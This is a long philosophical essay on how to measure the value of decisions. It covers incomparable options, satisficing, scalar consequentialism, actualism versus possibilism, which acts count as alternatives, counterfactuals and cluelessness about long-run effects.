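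This advice can leave the agent worse off when choices come one after another. Suppose she has the larger prize, $110, and someone offers to let her save the life instead. Neither is better, so she may swap. Before she saves the life, she is offered $100 in place of saving it. Again neither is better, so she may swap. She ends up with $100 when she could have kept $110. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a similar sequence with careers in law and music, and reports a reply by Broome. He argues that in choosing the life over $110, the agent has also chosen it over any smaller sum, so she should refuse the second swap unless she repudiates her first choice. That seems sensible, but it means that which choices are reasonable depends on her past choices as well as her current options.

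*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) argues that Sen's rule is unjustified for incomplete rankings, but it allows any option to be picked from a cycle, in which a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. It recommends treating all three as equally good, even though none of them is maximal, since each is worse than another.

### Incomparable or roughly equal

The life is unranked against the prizes because we chose a standard with that result. It is harder to say whether real values leave gaps like this. The usual argument that they do is what Chang (2002) calls the Small-Improvement Argument in *The Possibility of Parity*. Suppose neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a philosopher seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally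 good, the extra money would have made the legal career better. So neither is better, and they are not equally good.

One career may be better than the other, or the two may be equal, without our knowing which. Chang responds with a case where ignorance is harder to believe. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She judges that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is unclear what fact about her own taste she could be missing. Ignorance remains a more plausible explanation for careers, because she doesn't have the authority to judge them that she has over her own taste.

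Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. His argument relies on a principle about comparatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers have found many counterexamples to this principle.

Philosophers who accept that neither career is better, and that the two are not equal, disagree about how the careers are related. Some call them incomparable. Derek Parfit thought such things could be roughly equal. In his example, neither a poet nor a novelist is the worse candidate for a literary prize, and a second poet who is slightly better than the first need not be better than the novelist. Chang argues that besides better, worse and equal there is a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

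Chang argues against incomparability using Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so they are comparable. Chang thinks that one small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart is therefore also comparable to the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo.

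This looks a lot like the argument that a man with a full head of hair is bald because one hair never makes the difference. Chang denies that it is of that kind. But her premise is false for the standard in the prize example. If we cut the smaller prize a dollar at a time, the life remains unranked against it down to $1 but is better than $0, so the last dollar makes the difference between comparable and incomparable. Her premise therefore holds only if real values are less rigid than that standard, which is plausible for creativity but needs an argument.

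The views differ on the change in value when someone gives up one career for the other. If we are merely ignorant, the change is positive, negative or zero, and we might find out which by investigating further. If "better" is vague, there is no definite fact about which it is. If the careers are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. If they are on a par, there is a difference, but it favours neither career. Carlson, in a paper on defining parity, explains that Chang classes differences in value as zero or nonzero, and as biased or unbiased. A difference between things on a par is nonzero and unbiased.

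### Endless sets of options

There can also be no best option when the standard ranks every pair of options. Suppose an agent may name any whole number n, and the value of naming n is n. The baseline is naming nothing, which is worth 0. Naming any n from 1 upwards is a good choice, because it brings about a change of n. But naming n + 1 would always have been better, so no choice is even maximal. We can still measure the difference between any two choices, but not how far a choice falls short of the best, because there is no best option.

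Every option in a finite set can have a better one only if the ranking contains a cycle. Without a cycle, if we start with any option and keep moving to a better one, we never return to an earlier option, so we eventually run out.

There may be no best option even if the values have a ceiling. If naming n were worth 1 − 1/n, each choice would still be worse than the next, and none would reach 1. But each would fall short of 1 by 1/n, so the agent could make the shortfall as small as she liked by naming a large enough number. In the original game, the values have no ceiling, so a choice's shortfall can't be measured this way.

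Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls such cases Ever Better Situations. His example is a genie who will give you any degree of well-being you ask for, with no maximum. Sorensen holds that whatever you ask for, your choice is irrational. Many others think you can rationally ask for some arbitrarily high level. Sorensen has a point, since you could always have asked for more. But refusing to choose would be worse than asking for anything above your present level, and asking for a lot is better than asking for a little. Comparing the sizes of the changes can therefore still help you choose when no option is best.

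### Options that are good enough

Naming a high number and stopping there is a form of satisficing, which means taking an option that clears a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who was describing how people decide with limited time and information. According to Byron's *Introduction*, Simon's work influenced fields from computer science to evolutionary biology. A homeowner might settle on $300,000 as a satisfactory price, accept the first offer that reaches it, and lower the figure if none does. If waiting is costly, this may be the best policy overall.

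In his Tanner lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Michael Slote makes the more radical claim that people may rationally reject what is better for themselves in favour of what is good enough.

An option is good enough when V(a) ≥ t, where t is the threshold, and good when V(a) > V(baseline). Apart from exact ties, "good" is therefore the same as "good enough" with the threshold set at the baseline's value. If the threshold is set at the value of the best option, only optimal options are good enough. The clinic manager's options prevented 80, 100, 140 and 170 days of illness. With a threshold of 130, Saturday opening and hiring a nurse are good enough. With a threshold of 90, leaving things as they are is also good enough, although it was not good. Checking either verdict takes only two numbers, but a threshold, unlike a baseline, may be only somebody's opinion of what is enough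 and not a state of affairs.

*Optimization and Beyond* suggests that satisficing could be called a kind of optimising, with "good enough" as the thing to maximise. If every option above the threshold scores 1 and every other option scores 0, those above it all tie for best. But this scoring ignores the differences among the options above the threshold, which are what the dispute is about.

Slote also proposed satisficing as a moral theory, on which an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. Its appeal is that it lets us spend on ourselves some of what could do more good elsewhere. The standard objection is that it also permits people to prevent good for no reason. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* retells a case from Tim Mulgan in which a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. The agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag, or by shooting a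 bystander, Bob, so that he falls onto the tracks. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so it does about 90% as much good as using the sandbag. If 90% is good enough, the murder is permissible. The satisficer could raise the threshold, but this brings the theory closer to demanding the best.

"Good" still works as a measurement here. Compared with doing nothing, shooting Bob leaves nine more people alive, so by a standard that counts only lives it is a good decision with a shortfall of one life. The problem is treating a positive change, or passing any other threshold, as permission to act.

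Tucker replies that most defenders of satisficing never meant to permit gratuitous losses. They had in mind someone who wants as much good as possible but gives some up for a competing reason, such as her family's needs or another person's rights. A true satisficer settles for less even when nothing counts against taking more. Critics say that she always has some reason to take the better option and needs an opposing reason to justify refusing it. Tucker thinks this objection fails, but he also finds no good argument in the satisficer's favour and calls the result a kind of stalemate. Bob's case seems worse for the satisficer than a stalemate, because Bob has no reason to choose the gun over the sandbag.

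Richard Yetter Chappell instead applies the threshold to effort. On his view, as Slater presents it, an agent must do at least as much good as she could with a certain amount of effort. If she makes more effort than that, she must do as much good as that effort allows. In a case from Joe Horton, a building is about to crush two children. The agent can do nothing, save one child by letting her arms be crushed, or save both by making the same sacrifice. The sacrifice is so great that she may do nothing, but she may not save only one. Shooting Bob is likewise forbidden if pushing the sandbag takes no more effort.

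Slater then supposes that pushing the sandbag takes slightly more effort than shooting Bob. To use invented numbers, shooting Bob might take 5 units of effort and do 10 units of good, while pushing the sandbag takes 6 and does 10,000. If morality requires no effort in this situation, Chappell's view permits both acts, because each does the most good possible at its level of effort. Chappell could answer that morality surely requires 6 units of effort here. Slater considers and rejects ways of amending the view, which he also finds too strict in minor cases. It forbids taking your mother to your favourite restaurant if hers would have produced slightly more happiness for the same effort, even if you were free to stay at home.

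Weber (2025) proposes in *When Enough Is Not Enough* that the ratio of the good an act does to the burden it imposes must be high enough. In the example above, the ratios are 2 for the shooting and about 1,667 for the sandbag, so a suitable threshold would separate them. But a bare ratio is undefined for doing nothing, where both quantities are zero, and it can favour a trivial good with almost no burden over a large good with a moderate burden.

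### Only better and worse

All these theories divide acts into permissible and wrong. Norcross's scalar view has no such division at the fundamental level of morality, where acts are only better or worse than their alternatives by various amounts.

Norcross imagines that duty requires giving $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Only Smith's choice determines whether he does his duty, yet no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade him to give the larger amount, since persuading Jones would raise a dollar more. Norcross considers any threshold arbitrary, including the maximum. In a race, celebrating the winner and giving medals to the top three are both conventions.

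He gives a similar argument about the line between good and bad. Two gods are about to toss coins. Bart will create a world with a value of either +1 or −1, and Lisa one with a value of either +1 or +1 billion. If you can talk to only one of them, you should talk to Lisa, although only Bart's possible outcomes fall on both sides of zero. If he is right, the size of a change matters much more than whether it crosses zero.

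Shelly Kagan replied in the 2025 *Utilitas* exchange that none of this is a reason to give up the line between right and wrong. If giving $1,000 would do the most good, a maximiser can call gifts of $500 and $100 both wrong and still call the smaller one worse. Kagan grants that we have no extra reason to persuade someone just because their act would then become right. But he thinks rightness matters to the person who is acting. When an act is required, the reasons for it settle what to do, and anyone who does something else is making a mistake, which a ranking of acts from better to worse doesn't show.

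Kagan was also puzzled that Norcross still has a use for "right", to mean "at least as good as the appropriate alternative", where the conversational context determines which alternative is appropriate. Kagan asked why a maximising or satisficing theory couldn't adopt this account of rightness if a scalar theory can. Norcross answers that his account is about the word "right". Maximisers and satisficers disagree about what rightness is but agree that there is such a property. Norcross denies that there is one, because "right", like "good" and "harm", picks out different properties in different conversations.

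Norcross uses an example to argue against the idea that rightness matters to the agent herself. You wake up with a hangover and remember two decisions from the day before. In one, you were inclined towards A, but B was 10 units better and was the best option. In the other, you were inclined towards C, but D was 11 units better. A further option, E, was better still, but you had ruled it out. A friend talked you into B or D, but not both, and you can't remember which. A utilitarian should hope that it was D, even though she would then have done the right thing in neither case.

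Adding up the two shortfalls gives the same result. If E is better than D by e units, the total is 11 + e if your friend persuaded you to do B, and 10 + e if she persuaded you to do D. But counting the decisions with a shortfall of zero would favour B. Norcross's case is therefore a good reason to care more about the size of a shortfall than about whether it is zero.

Kagan could accept this, because his claim is about what settles a choice while the agent is still making it. Norcross asks in reply what it would mean to conform perfectly to morality. If it means acting on the strongest balance of reasons, he thinks his arguments against maximising apply again. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, argues that the core insights of the maximising, satisficing and scalar views do not really conflict. But the views have different implications for the agent who may name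 any number. A maximiser has to call every number a mistake, so trying to avoid mistakes does not help the agent choose. A satisficer can approve of some numbers but has no obvious reason to start at a million instead of a million and one. On the scalar view, the agent learns only that higher is better, which is true and is probably all there is to know. But the scalar view does not help her choose between the life and the $110, because neither is better than the other.

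## Which actions count as alternatives

A decision is optimal only relative to a list of options, so adding an option can make it no longer optimal. Suppose a neighbouring clinic offers to share its telephone advice line, which would let the manager prevent 190 days of illness a month. Hiring a nurse would still prevent 170, 70 more than leaving things as they are, so it is as good as before. But it is no longer optimal, because it now has a shortfall of 20 days from the best option. A new option can raise the value of the best option but never lower it, so the shortfalls of existing options can only grow or stay the same. The change measured for each existing option stays the same unless the baseline is picked from the list, as it is when we compare each option with the best alternative.

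The obvious list of alternatives is everything the agent can do. People can do most things in more than one way, and it matters how finely we distinguish those ways.

### How much detail to include

In an invented example, a woman can go to a meeting or stay home. If she goes, she can help settle a dispute, which is worth 8, or pick a quarrel, which is worth 1. Staying home is worth 5. She is in a bad mood and would quarrel if she went, though nothing would force her to.

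| List | Option | Value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Go | 1 | 4 |
| Short | Stay | 5 | 0 |
| Detailed | Go and help | 8 | 0 |
| Detailed | Go and quarrel | 1 | 7 |
| Detailed | Stay | 5 | 3 |

Staying at home is optimal on the short list but not on the detailed one, although both lists describe the same situation. The level of detail also affects which actions are good. Compared with staying, going brings about a change of −4, while going and helping brings about a change of +3.

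*Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* traces this difficulty to work by Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda in the 1960s. Castañeda thought it made utilitarianism contradict itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates his argument with a teacher who would do the most good by both opening the window and shutting the door. He ought to do both, so he ought to do each. But if an act is obligatory only when it is better than every alternative, each of the two acts must be better than the other. Bergström replied that they are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both. That answers Castañeda, but it doesn't help with the meeting, where the options on each list already exclude one another.

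One proposal, called maximalism, is to assess only the most detailed options. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, defends it with the case of a doctor whose patient needs an injection. The right dose would cure him, and the wrong dose would kill him. Without an injection, he would stay ill for a few days until another doctor treated him. The doctor despises his race and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected him, she would give the wrong dose. If we assess every option, however detailed, by what would happen if she took it, she ought to inject the right dose but also ought not to inject him. Portmore assesses the most detailed options first. Injecting the right dose is permissible, and she can't do that without injecting him, so injecting him is permissible too.

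There may be no most detailed option. For example, one way to think of a number greater than 10 is to think of a number greater than 11, and so on. Portmore therefore allows us to stop adding detail once it makes no difference to anything that matters. The clinic manager need not distinguish using a blue pen to hire a nurse from using a black one.

Gustafsson defends the opposite proposal, Bentham's test, which compares each act only with not doing it. By this test the woman ought to stay at home (5 against 1), but she also ought to go and help, which is better than anything she would do otherwise. She can't do both. Gustafsson replies that if she did go and help, it would no longer be true that she would quarrel if she went, and so it would no longer be true that she ought to stay. She can therefore avoid doing anything wrong, but only by taking the best option on the detailed list. (This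 escape is not always open. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* (2019) he argues that, on standard assumptions about free will and counterfactuals, there are cases where no available act would comply with consequentialism if the agent did it.)

Jacob Ross objects that Bentham's test requires terrible acts. In his example, Ace is about to give his granddaughter a fatal glass of arsenic by accident. Drain cleaner would injure her severely but not kill her, so by this test he ought to give her drain cleaner. The same goes for bleach and ammonia. Gustafsson answers that Ace would still be acting wrongly, because he would be failing to give her water. This is right, but it means that Ace has to consider all the test's verdicts together before he acts on any of them. Ranking the drinks would be a faster way to choose water.

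A case from Holly Goldman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, shows what can go wrong if we judge the parts of an action separately. A driver in a tunnel is behind a slow truck. With invented values, her options are:

| | Don't accelerate | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 3 | 0 (hits the truck) |
| Change lanes | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a driver behind a truck is going to change lanes without accelerating. If we treat the lane change as fixed, it would be better for her to accelerate. If we treat her not accelerating as fixed, it would be better for her to stay in lane. But if she both accelerated and stayed in lane, she would hit the truck. Goldman concluded that we should not treat something the agent is freely doing as fixed when we assess what else she should do at that moment. The list of alternatives should therefore contain all four combinations of changing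 lanes or staying in lane, and accelerating or not.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter think that the right list of options depends on the question. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set of them. The list is going and not going if we ask whether the woman should go, but it is the detailed list if we ask what she should do. Gustafsson objects that staying at home is then both wrong and not wrong. We can avoid the contradiction by saying which list we are using, much as Sinnott-Armstrong would have us name the alternative. Staying is the better option on the short list and the second best of the three on the detailed list. But she needs the detailed list to know what to do, because the short one leaves out the best thing she can do.

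### Professor Procrastinate

The woman could decide both to go and to be helpful in a single choice. The list of alternatives is harder to draw up when one choice comes after another. Jackson and Pargetter's 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" discusses such a case, which Nair quotes at length in *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best result would be for him to accept and then write the review. But if he accepted, then although nothing would prevent him from writing the review, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst result. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting and not writing is worth 0.

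| | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Change from accepting, compared with declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actualist | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Possibilist | 10 | 6 | +4 |

Actualists assess accepting by what the professor would do if he accepted, so they think he should decline. Possibilists assess it by the best he could then do, so they think he should accept. They can agree on all the facts, including that he could accept and write but wouldn't. Both sides also usually assume that there is a fact about what he would do.

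Possibilism has the advantage of avoiding the problem of detail. If the value of going to the meeting is the value of the best way of going, it is 8 on either list, and staying at home is never optimal. Gustafsson makes the general point that for a possibilist it doesn't matter which set of alternatives we use.

The main objection to possibilism is that an agent who does as it requires may bring about the worst outcome. If the professor accepts, nobody gets a review. However high the stakes, possibilists must still say that he ought to accept. Christopher Woodard gives a case where only the agent's own interests are involved. Smith would benefit most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board. It is hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket.

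Possibilists usually reply that the professor ought to accept and write, but if he isn't going to write, he ought to decline. They can also agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. This reply may save possibilism as a theory of obligation, but possibilists who give it concede that accepting would in fact make things worse, which is what we want to know when we measure the change a decision brings about.

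The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, and nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He could easily avoid killing anyone on either day. Actualists have to say that he should kill someone today. The nearest-situation baseline had the same problem in the case of the violent man who choked a woman.

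Possibilism can also be too lenient. Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and in either case he could give money to charity tomorrow. Either evening followed by the donation would be optimal. But if he plays games tonight, he will spend the money on more games. A possibilist has to permit the games because Andy could still give the money away, whereas an actualist can require him to read.

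Actualists disagree with one another because they still have to choose a list of alternatives. Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and write. Their defence, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, is the same one Gustafsson gives for Bentham's test. If the professor did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write, so the reason to decline would be gone. Nair shows that other actualist theories reach different verdicts. G. E. Moore compared an act with every act incompatible with it, so on his view declining is not obligatory, because accepting and writing is better. On a more recent version, an act is permissible if no incompatible act is better. Declining is then impermissible because accepting and writing is better, and accepting is impermissible because declining is better, yet accepting and writing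 is permissible.

### What the agent can settle now

Portmore thinks the case leaves out a crucial detail: whether the professor could ensure that he writes the review by resolving now to do it. If he could, accepting and writing is one of his present options, and he should take it. If he would put off the review whatever he resolved today, his only present options are accepting, worth 0, and declining, worth 6, so he should decline. Portmore says that such a professor has no more control today over his later self than Portmore has over whether Congress will amend the constitution to ban private gun ownership.

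Views of this kind are called securitism. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Probabilism* that a set of acts is securable for an agent if she can now form an intention that would lead her to carry it out. The murderer no longer has an easy excuse. If he could resolve today to kill nobody on either day and keep to it, he should do so. But if no resolution of his would last until tomorrow, securitists must also say that he should kill someone today.

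Ross raises another difficulty with the case of Sally, a good person whom kidnappers will corrupt. No intention she can form now would stop her from killing at least one person in five years, though she can now make sure she kills only one, not two. When the time comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. On Portmore's view, killing one person is part of the best course open to her now, but in five years she ought to kill nobody. Ross wants a theory on which she ought all along to kill nobody. That seems right for obligations, but two decisions made five years apart can have different lists of alternatives, and there is nothing odd about measuring each decision against its own list.

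Securitism seems the best of these views for measuring decisions, because a decision deserves credit only for what it can settle. The agent's later choices are then facts to predict, like other people's choices. We can still compare the whole course of action with the best course separately. Suppose the professor can't bind himself, accepts anyway and doesn't write. Accepting had a shortfall of 6, because declining was worth 6. Not writing had a shortfall of 10, because by then he could have written. These shortfalls add up to 16, but the whole course has a shortfall of only 10, so we can't measure a course by adding up the shortfalls of its successive decisions. Declining would have had no shortfall as a decision, although the course would still have been 4 below the best.

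Michael McKinsey applies a similar idea to obligation. He ranks the courses of action open to the agent over her whole life. The professor's primary obligation is to accept and write, but because he won't do both, he has a secondary obligation to decline. This view keeps the possibilist's standard but doesn't treat everything below it as equally wrong.

### Options the agent cannot identify

An agent may also be unable to do the best thing because she doesn't know what it is. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, says that she can't beat the chess champion Karpov, although some sequence of moves open to her would win. She thinks we likewise can't produce the best consequences through our actions. Since we ought to do only what we can, she concludes that it is false that we always ought to produce them. On her account, an agent can do something only if choosing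 to do it would make it likely. Pete Sampras, for example, can serve an ace against most tennis players because he often will if he tries.

Carlson replied with the example of a safe. Suppose the code is 448-961-5237. You can dial any ten digits, so you can dial these, and dialling them would open the safe. He suggests that there is therefore a sense in which you can open it. Andrić (2016) sides with Howard-Snyder on this point and cites Eric Wiland's example that you can't write an article explaining how to cure AIDS. By Carlson's reasoning it seems that you could, since you can type any sequence of letters.

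But Andrić thinks consequentialism survives, because it requires the chess player to make certain moves, beginning perhaps with the king's pawn, and she can make them. She ought to make them because they would have the best consequences, but producing the best consequences is not a further thing she has to do. In a later chapter Andrić is less favourable to consequentialism, arguing that the considerations behind "ought implies can" also count against requiring acts like these.

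We can measure an action's shortfall without deciding whether the agent was obliged to act differently. Suppose the safe contains $1,000,000, you have one attempt, and you can take $100 instead of trying. Dialling the correct code, 448-961-5237, counts as an alternative because you can press those keys, so taking the $100 has a shortfall of $999,900. That is true of the results, but it wouldn't help you choose. There are ten billion possible codes, so if they all seem equally likely, trying one is worth a hundredth of a cent on average, and taking the $100 is the sensible choice.

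That calculation depends on how we describe the options. If we listed "dial the correct code" as one of them, it would be worth $1,000,000 for certain and would beat the $100. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, rules out such options by requiring that an option's description imply nothing the agent is unsure of. In his example, you are deciding whether to eat a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose you think it is 90% likely to be a tutsan berry. Eating a blueberry is worth 1, being poisoned −100 and eating nothing 0. Eating the berry is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.9 on average, which is worse than eating nothing. "Eat a blueberry" would be worth 1 and beat eating nothing, because that description excludes the poison. Even if the berry is a blueberry, so that both descriptions fit the same act, only "eat the berry" belongs on your list of options.

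Schwarz considers requiring more than certainty that you can do what the description says. You would also have to be able to become certain that you are doing it just by deciding to do it. Suppose you have one berry of each kind and can't tell them apart. You know that you can eat the blueberry, since you can eat either one, but "eat the blueberry" fails the test because deciding to eat it wouldn't make you certain that you were. "Dial the correct code" fails for the same reason. "Dial 448-961-5237" seems to pass, at least if we ignore the chance of slipping. The requirement therefore keeps the winning act on the list and removes only the description that reveals that it wins.

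Taken strictly, though, the test excludes almost everything. You can't even be completely certain that you will raise your arm, because your muscles might have just stopped working. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, proposes that options are typically decisions the agent is certain she can make, so deciding to raise your arm is an option whether or not the arm goes up. Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but notes that people can also be unsure about their decisions, for example if they doubt their willpower.

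But Schwarz also requires the options to distinguish every act the agent could choose, which calls for more detailed descriptions. An experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind by tiny changes in his joints, and he has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different positions. "Shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish them. A list of the exact forces in his joints would, but he doesn't know what those forces are, and it would be absurd to call him irrational for missing a prize that depended on one exact setting. Schwarz therefore gives each possible decision its own label, which describes nothing. With these labels, a model of the marksman's choice can represent the shots as different options without assuming that he knows anything about his joints.

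## Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

Most shortfalls and most changes depend on the value of an option that the agent did not take. But an option that nobody takes has no consequences. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines someone who helps an old lady across the street when he could have gone to the pub. Helping her has consequences, but going to the pub has none, because he doesn't go. If we compared only actual consequences, helping her would trivially have both the best and the worst consequences, because it is the only one of the options he took.

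We therefore have to compare it with what would have happened. Carlson, Gustafsson and Portmore, whom Hájek quotes, each define the outcome of an act as the possible world that would be actual if the agent performed it. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including all of history. If no single world would have been actual, it is unclear what number V should assign to the option.

### The most similar situation

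A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The usual way to assess one comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. To assess "if P had been true, Q would have been true", we take the possible worlds where P is true that are otherwise most similar to ours, and check whether Q is true there. Stalnaker assumes there is always exactly one most similar world, while Lewis allows ties and requires Q to be true in all the tied worlds.

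What would have happened if an agent had acted differently depends on which similarities to the actual case we count. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, retells Frank Jackson's example of Fred, who teeters on the edge of a high roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so he would have lived. Both remarks seem true in their own contexts. The first speaker keeps the past as it was, without a net, and the second changes the past to explain the jump. For decisions, McNamara follows Lewis in using the first reading, on which stepping down saved Fred's life, because that reading captures what an act causes.

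Keeping the past as it was is harder if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the state of the whole world at one time, together with the laws, settles everything that happens afterwards. With the same past and the same laws, Fred would still step down, so a world where he jumps must differ from ours in its past or its laws. Lewis proposed a small miracle, a minor violation of our laws just before the jump. Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws and changes the past all the way back, but only in microscopic details. On either proposal, the world where Fred jumps still has no net.

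### Chance, loose descriptions and clumsiness

Hájek argues that this method rarely gives an untaken option a definite outcome. In an invented example, someone offers you a bet on a fair coin whose outcome is a matter of real chance. She will toss it only if you accept, and you win $30 on heads and lose $10 on tails. You decline. The most similar worlds where you accept include both heads worlds and tails worlds, so on Lewis's account it is false that the coin would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. Stalnaker holds that one of these worlds is the most similar but that it is indeterminate which, so neither statement is true on his account either. We therefore can't truthfully say that declining had a shortfall of $30, or that it had a shortfall of zero.

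Countless chance events of this kind would have followed an untaken act, including conceptions, since which sperm reaches an egg is plausibly a matter of chance. Hájek concludes that there is no particular child who would have been conceived next if the man had gone to the pub, and no fact about the total joys and sorrows of that child's descendants.

This matters even when the stakes are immediate. Suppose a psychopath could connect a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected it, because the coin might land tails. A theory based only on what would happen therefore leaves out what is wrong with connecting it. One could answer that everyone would certainly be exposed to a risk, which is bad in itself. Hájek replies that this counts the badness of the risk but not the badness of the deaths. He seems to be right,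 since exposure to risk has no weight under a standard that counts only lives.

Even if determinism is true, the description of the act is too loose to settle what would have happened. "If he had gone to the pub" leaves open how he would have gone. He might have arrived 17 milliseconds after 6:03 and 24 seconds, or 18 milliseconds after, and nothing makes it true that he would have done one rather than the other. This wouldn't matter if every way of going led to a worse future than helping the old lady did. But small differences in timing change who is born. One arrival time might lead to generations of saints and the next to generations of tyrants, so some of the possible futures are better than the actual one and others are worse.

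We could describe the act exactly, down to the millisecond and the movements of his hands. Perhaps there is then a fact about what would follow, but he can't choose to arrive at 17 milliseconds rather than 18. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. The man could not use the information even if God told him which arrival time was best. No intermediate level of detail helps. He can choose to arrive within a particular second but perhaps not within a particular tenth of a second, and even a tenth of a second allows very different futures.

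An exact description of the man might not be enough, because deterministic laws settle what happens only given the state of the whole world. The natural reply is to keep everything else as it actually was. If you decline to bet on a coin that someone tosses anyway, and it lands heads, we say that you would have won. Hájek answers that any bodily movement slightly disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, so very little is strictly independent of what you do. He adds that there may be many equally good ways to alter the past or the laws so that the man ends up in the pub. These points are more convincing for claims about the next century than for claims about a coin already in the air.

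If Hájek is right, the problem affects "good" as well as "optimal". The agent doing nothing, the agent being absent and the nearest situation without the act are all usually hypothetical. When there is no fact about what would have happened in them, there is no fact about the size of a change measured from them, just as there is none about the size of a shortfall. Measuring from the state before the act avoids this problem, because both the earlier state and the later history are actual, but it also makes the doctor's treatment of her dying patient count as bad.

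### Facts that exist but cannot be known

An older and more familiar worry, known as cluelessness, is that the facts exist but we cannot know them. It comes mainly from James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), whose central example Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Judged by its consequences, sparing her may have been a disaster, and Richard had no way of knowing. If God told Richard what would follow, he would no longer be clueless, but on Hájek's view there is often no such fact for God to tell him.

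In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains how acts that are much smaller can have effects on this scale. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you both reach every later point on your way home at a slightly different time than you otherwise would have. You delay some people by a few seconds and change who bumps into whom. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does, including having children, is partly an effect of your stopping.

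The number of people whose existence depends on your act is likely to grow with each generation, although some philosophers have hoped that such effects fade over time.

Greaves also rejects the hope that the good and bad effects cancel out, by treating the effects as a random walk. Suppose each effect is equally likely to add 1 to the value of the future or subtract 1, independently of the others. After n effects, the total's average distance from zero is proportional to the square root of n, and is about 80 after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million. Most of the effects cancel, but 800 is still far more than the benefit of helping one person across the road. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

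### When unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation

The effects may still cancel in the expected change. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping her might do so too. If each possibility has probability p and a dictator does D units of harm, the first contributes −pD to the expected change from helping and the second contributes +pD, so the sum is zero however large D is. If all the unforeseeable effects cancel in pairs like this, only the foreseeable ones affect the expected change. Helping her is then good in expectation, though it may well turn out to be bad.

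The two probabilities must be equal for this to work. Greaves relies on a version of the principle of indifference, by which we should give possibilities equal probability when our evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that someone will take a single-coloured book from her shelf, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which gives red a probability of 1/2, or into red, blue, yellow and so on, which gives red a much lower probability. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do. Greaves replies that the puzzle shows only that the principle needs restricting. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an exactly matching and equally plausible story in which not helping does. This seems right, and the colours of the book have no such symmetry.

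In other cases the reasons on the two sides do not match. When Greaves wrote, charity evaluators ranked the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets, very highly because of the deaths it prevents among children under five. Preventing these deaths also affects the size of the population. The children grow up and may have children of their own, and lower child mortality changes how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be better and serious arguments that it would be worse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. They are not mirror images, so we have no reason to treat them as cancelling. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, as opposed to the simple kind in the old lady's case. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction and takes the whole problem to be worse than Greaves believes.)

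A range of probabilities can represent such uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct benefit of a donation is 10 and its effect through population is either +100 or −100. If the evidence supports any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 for the bad effect, the expected change ranges from +30 to −10, so the donation is neither clearly good nor clearly bad in expectation.

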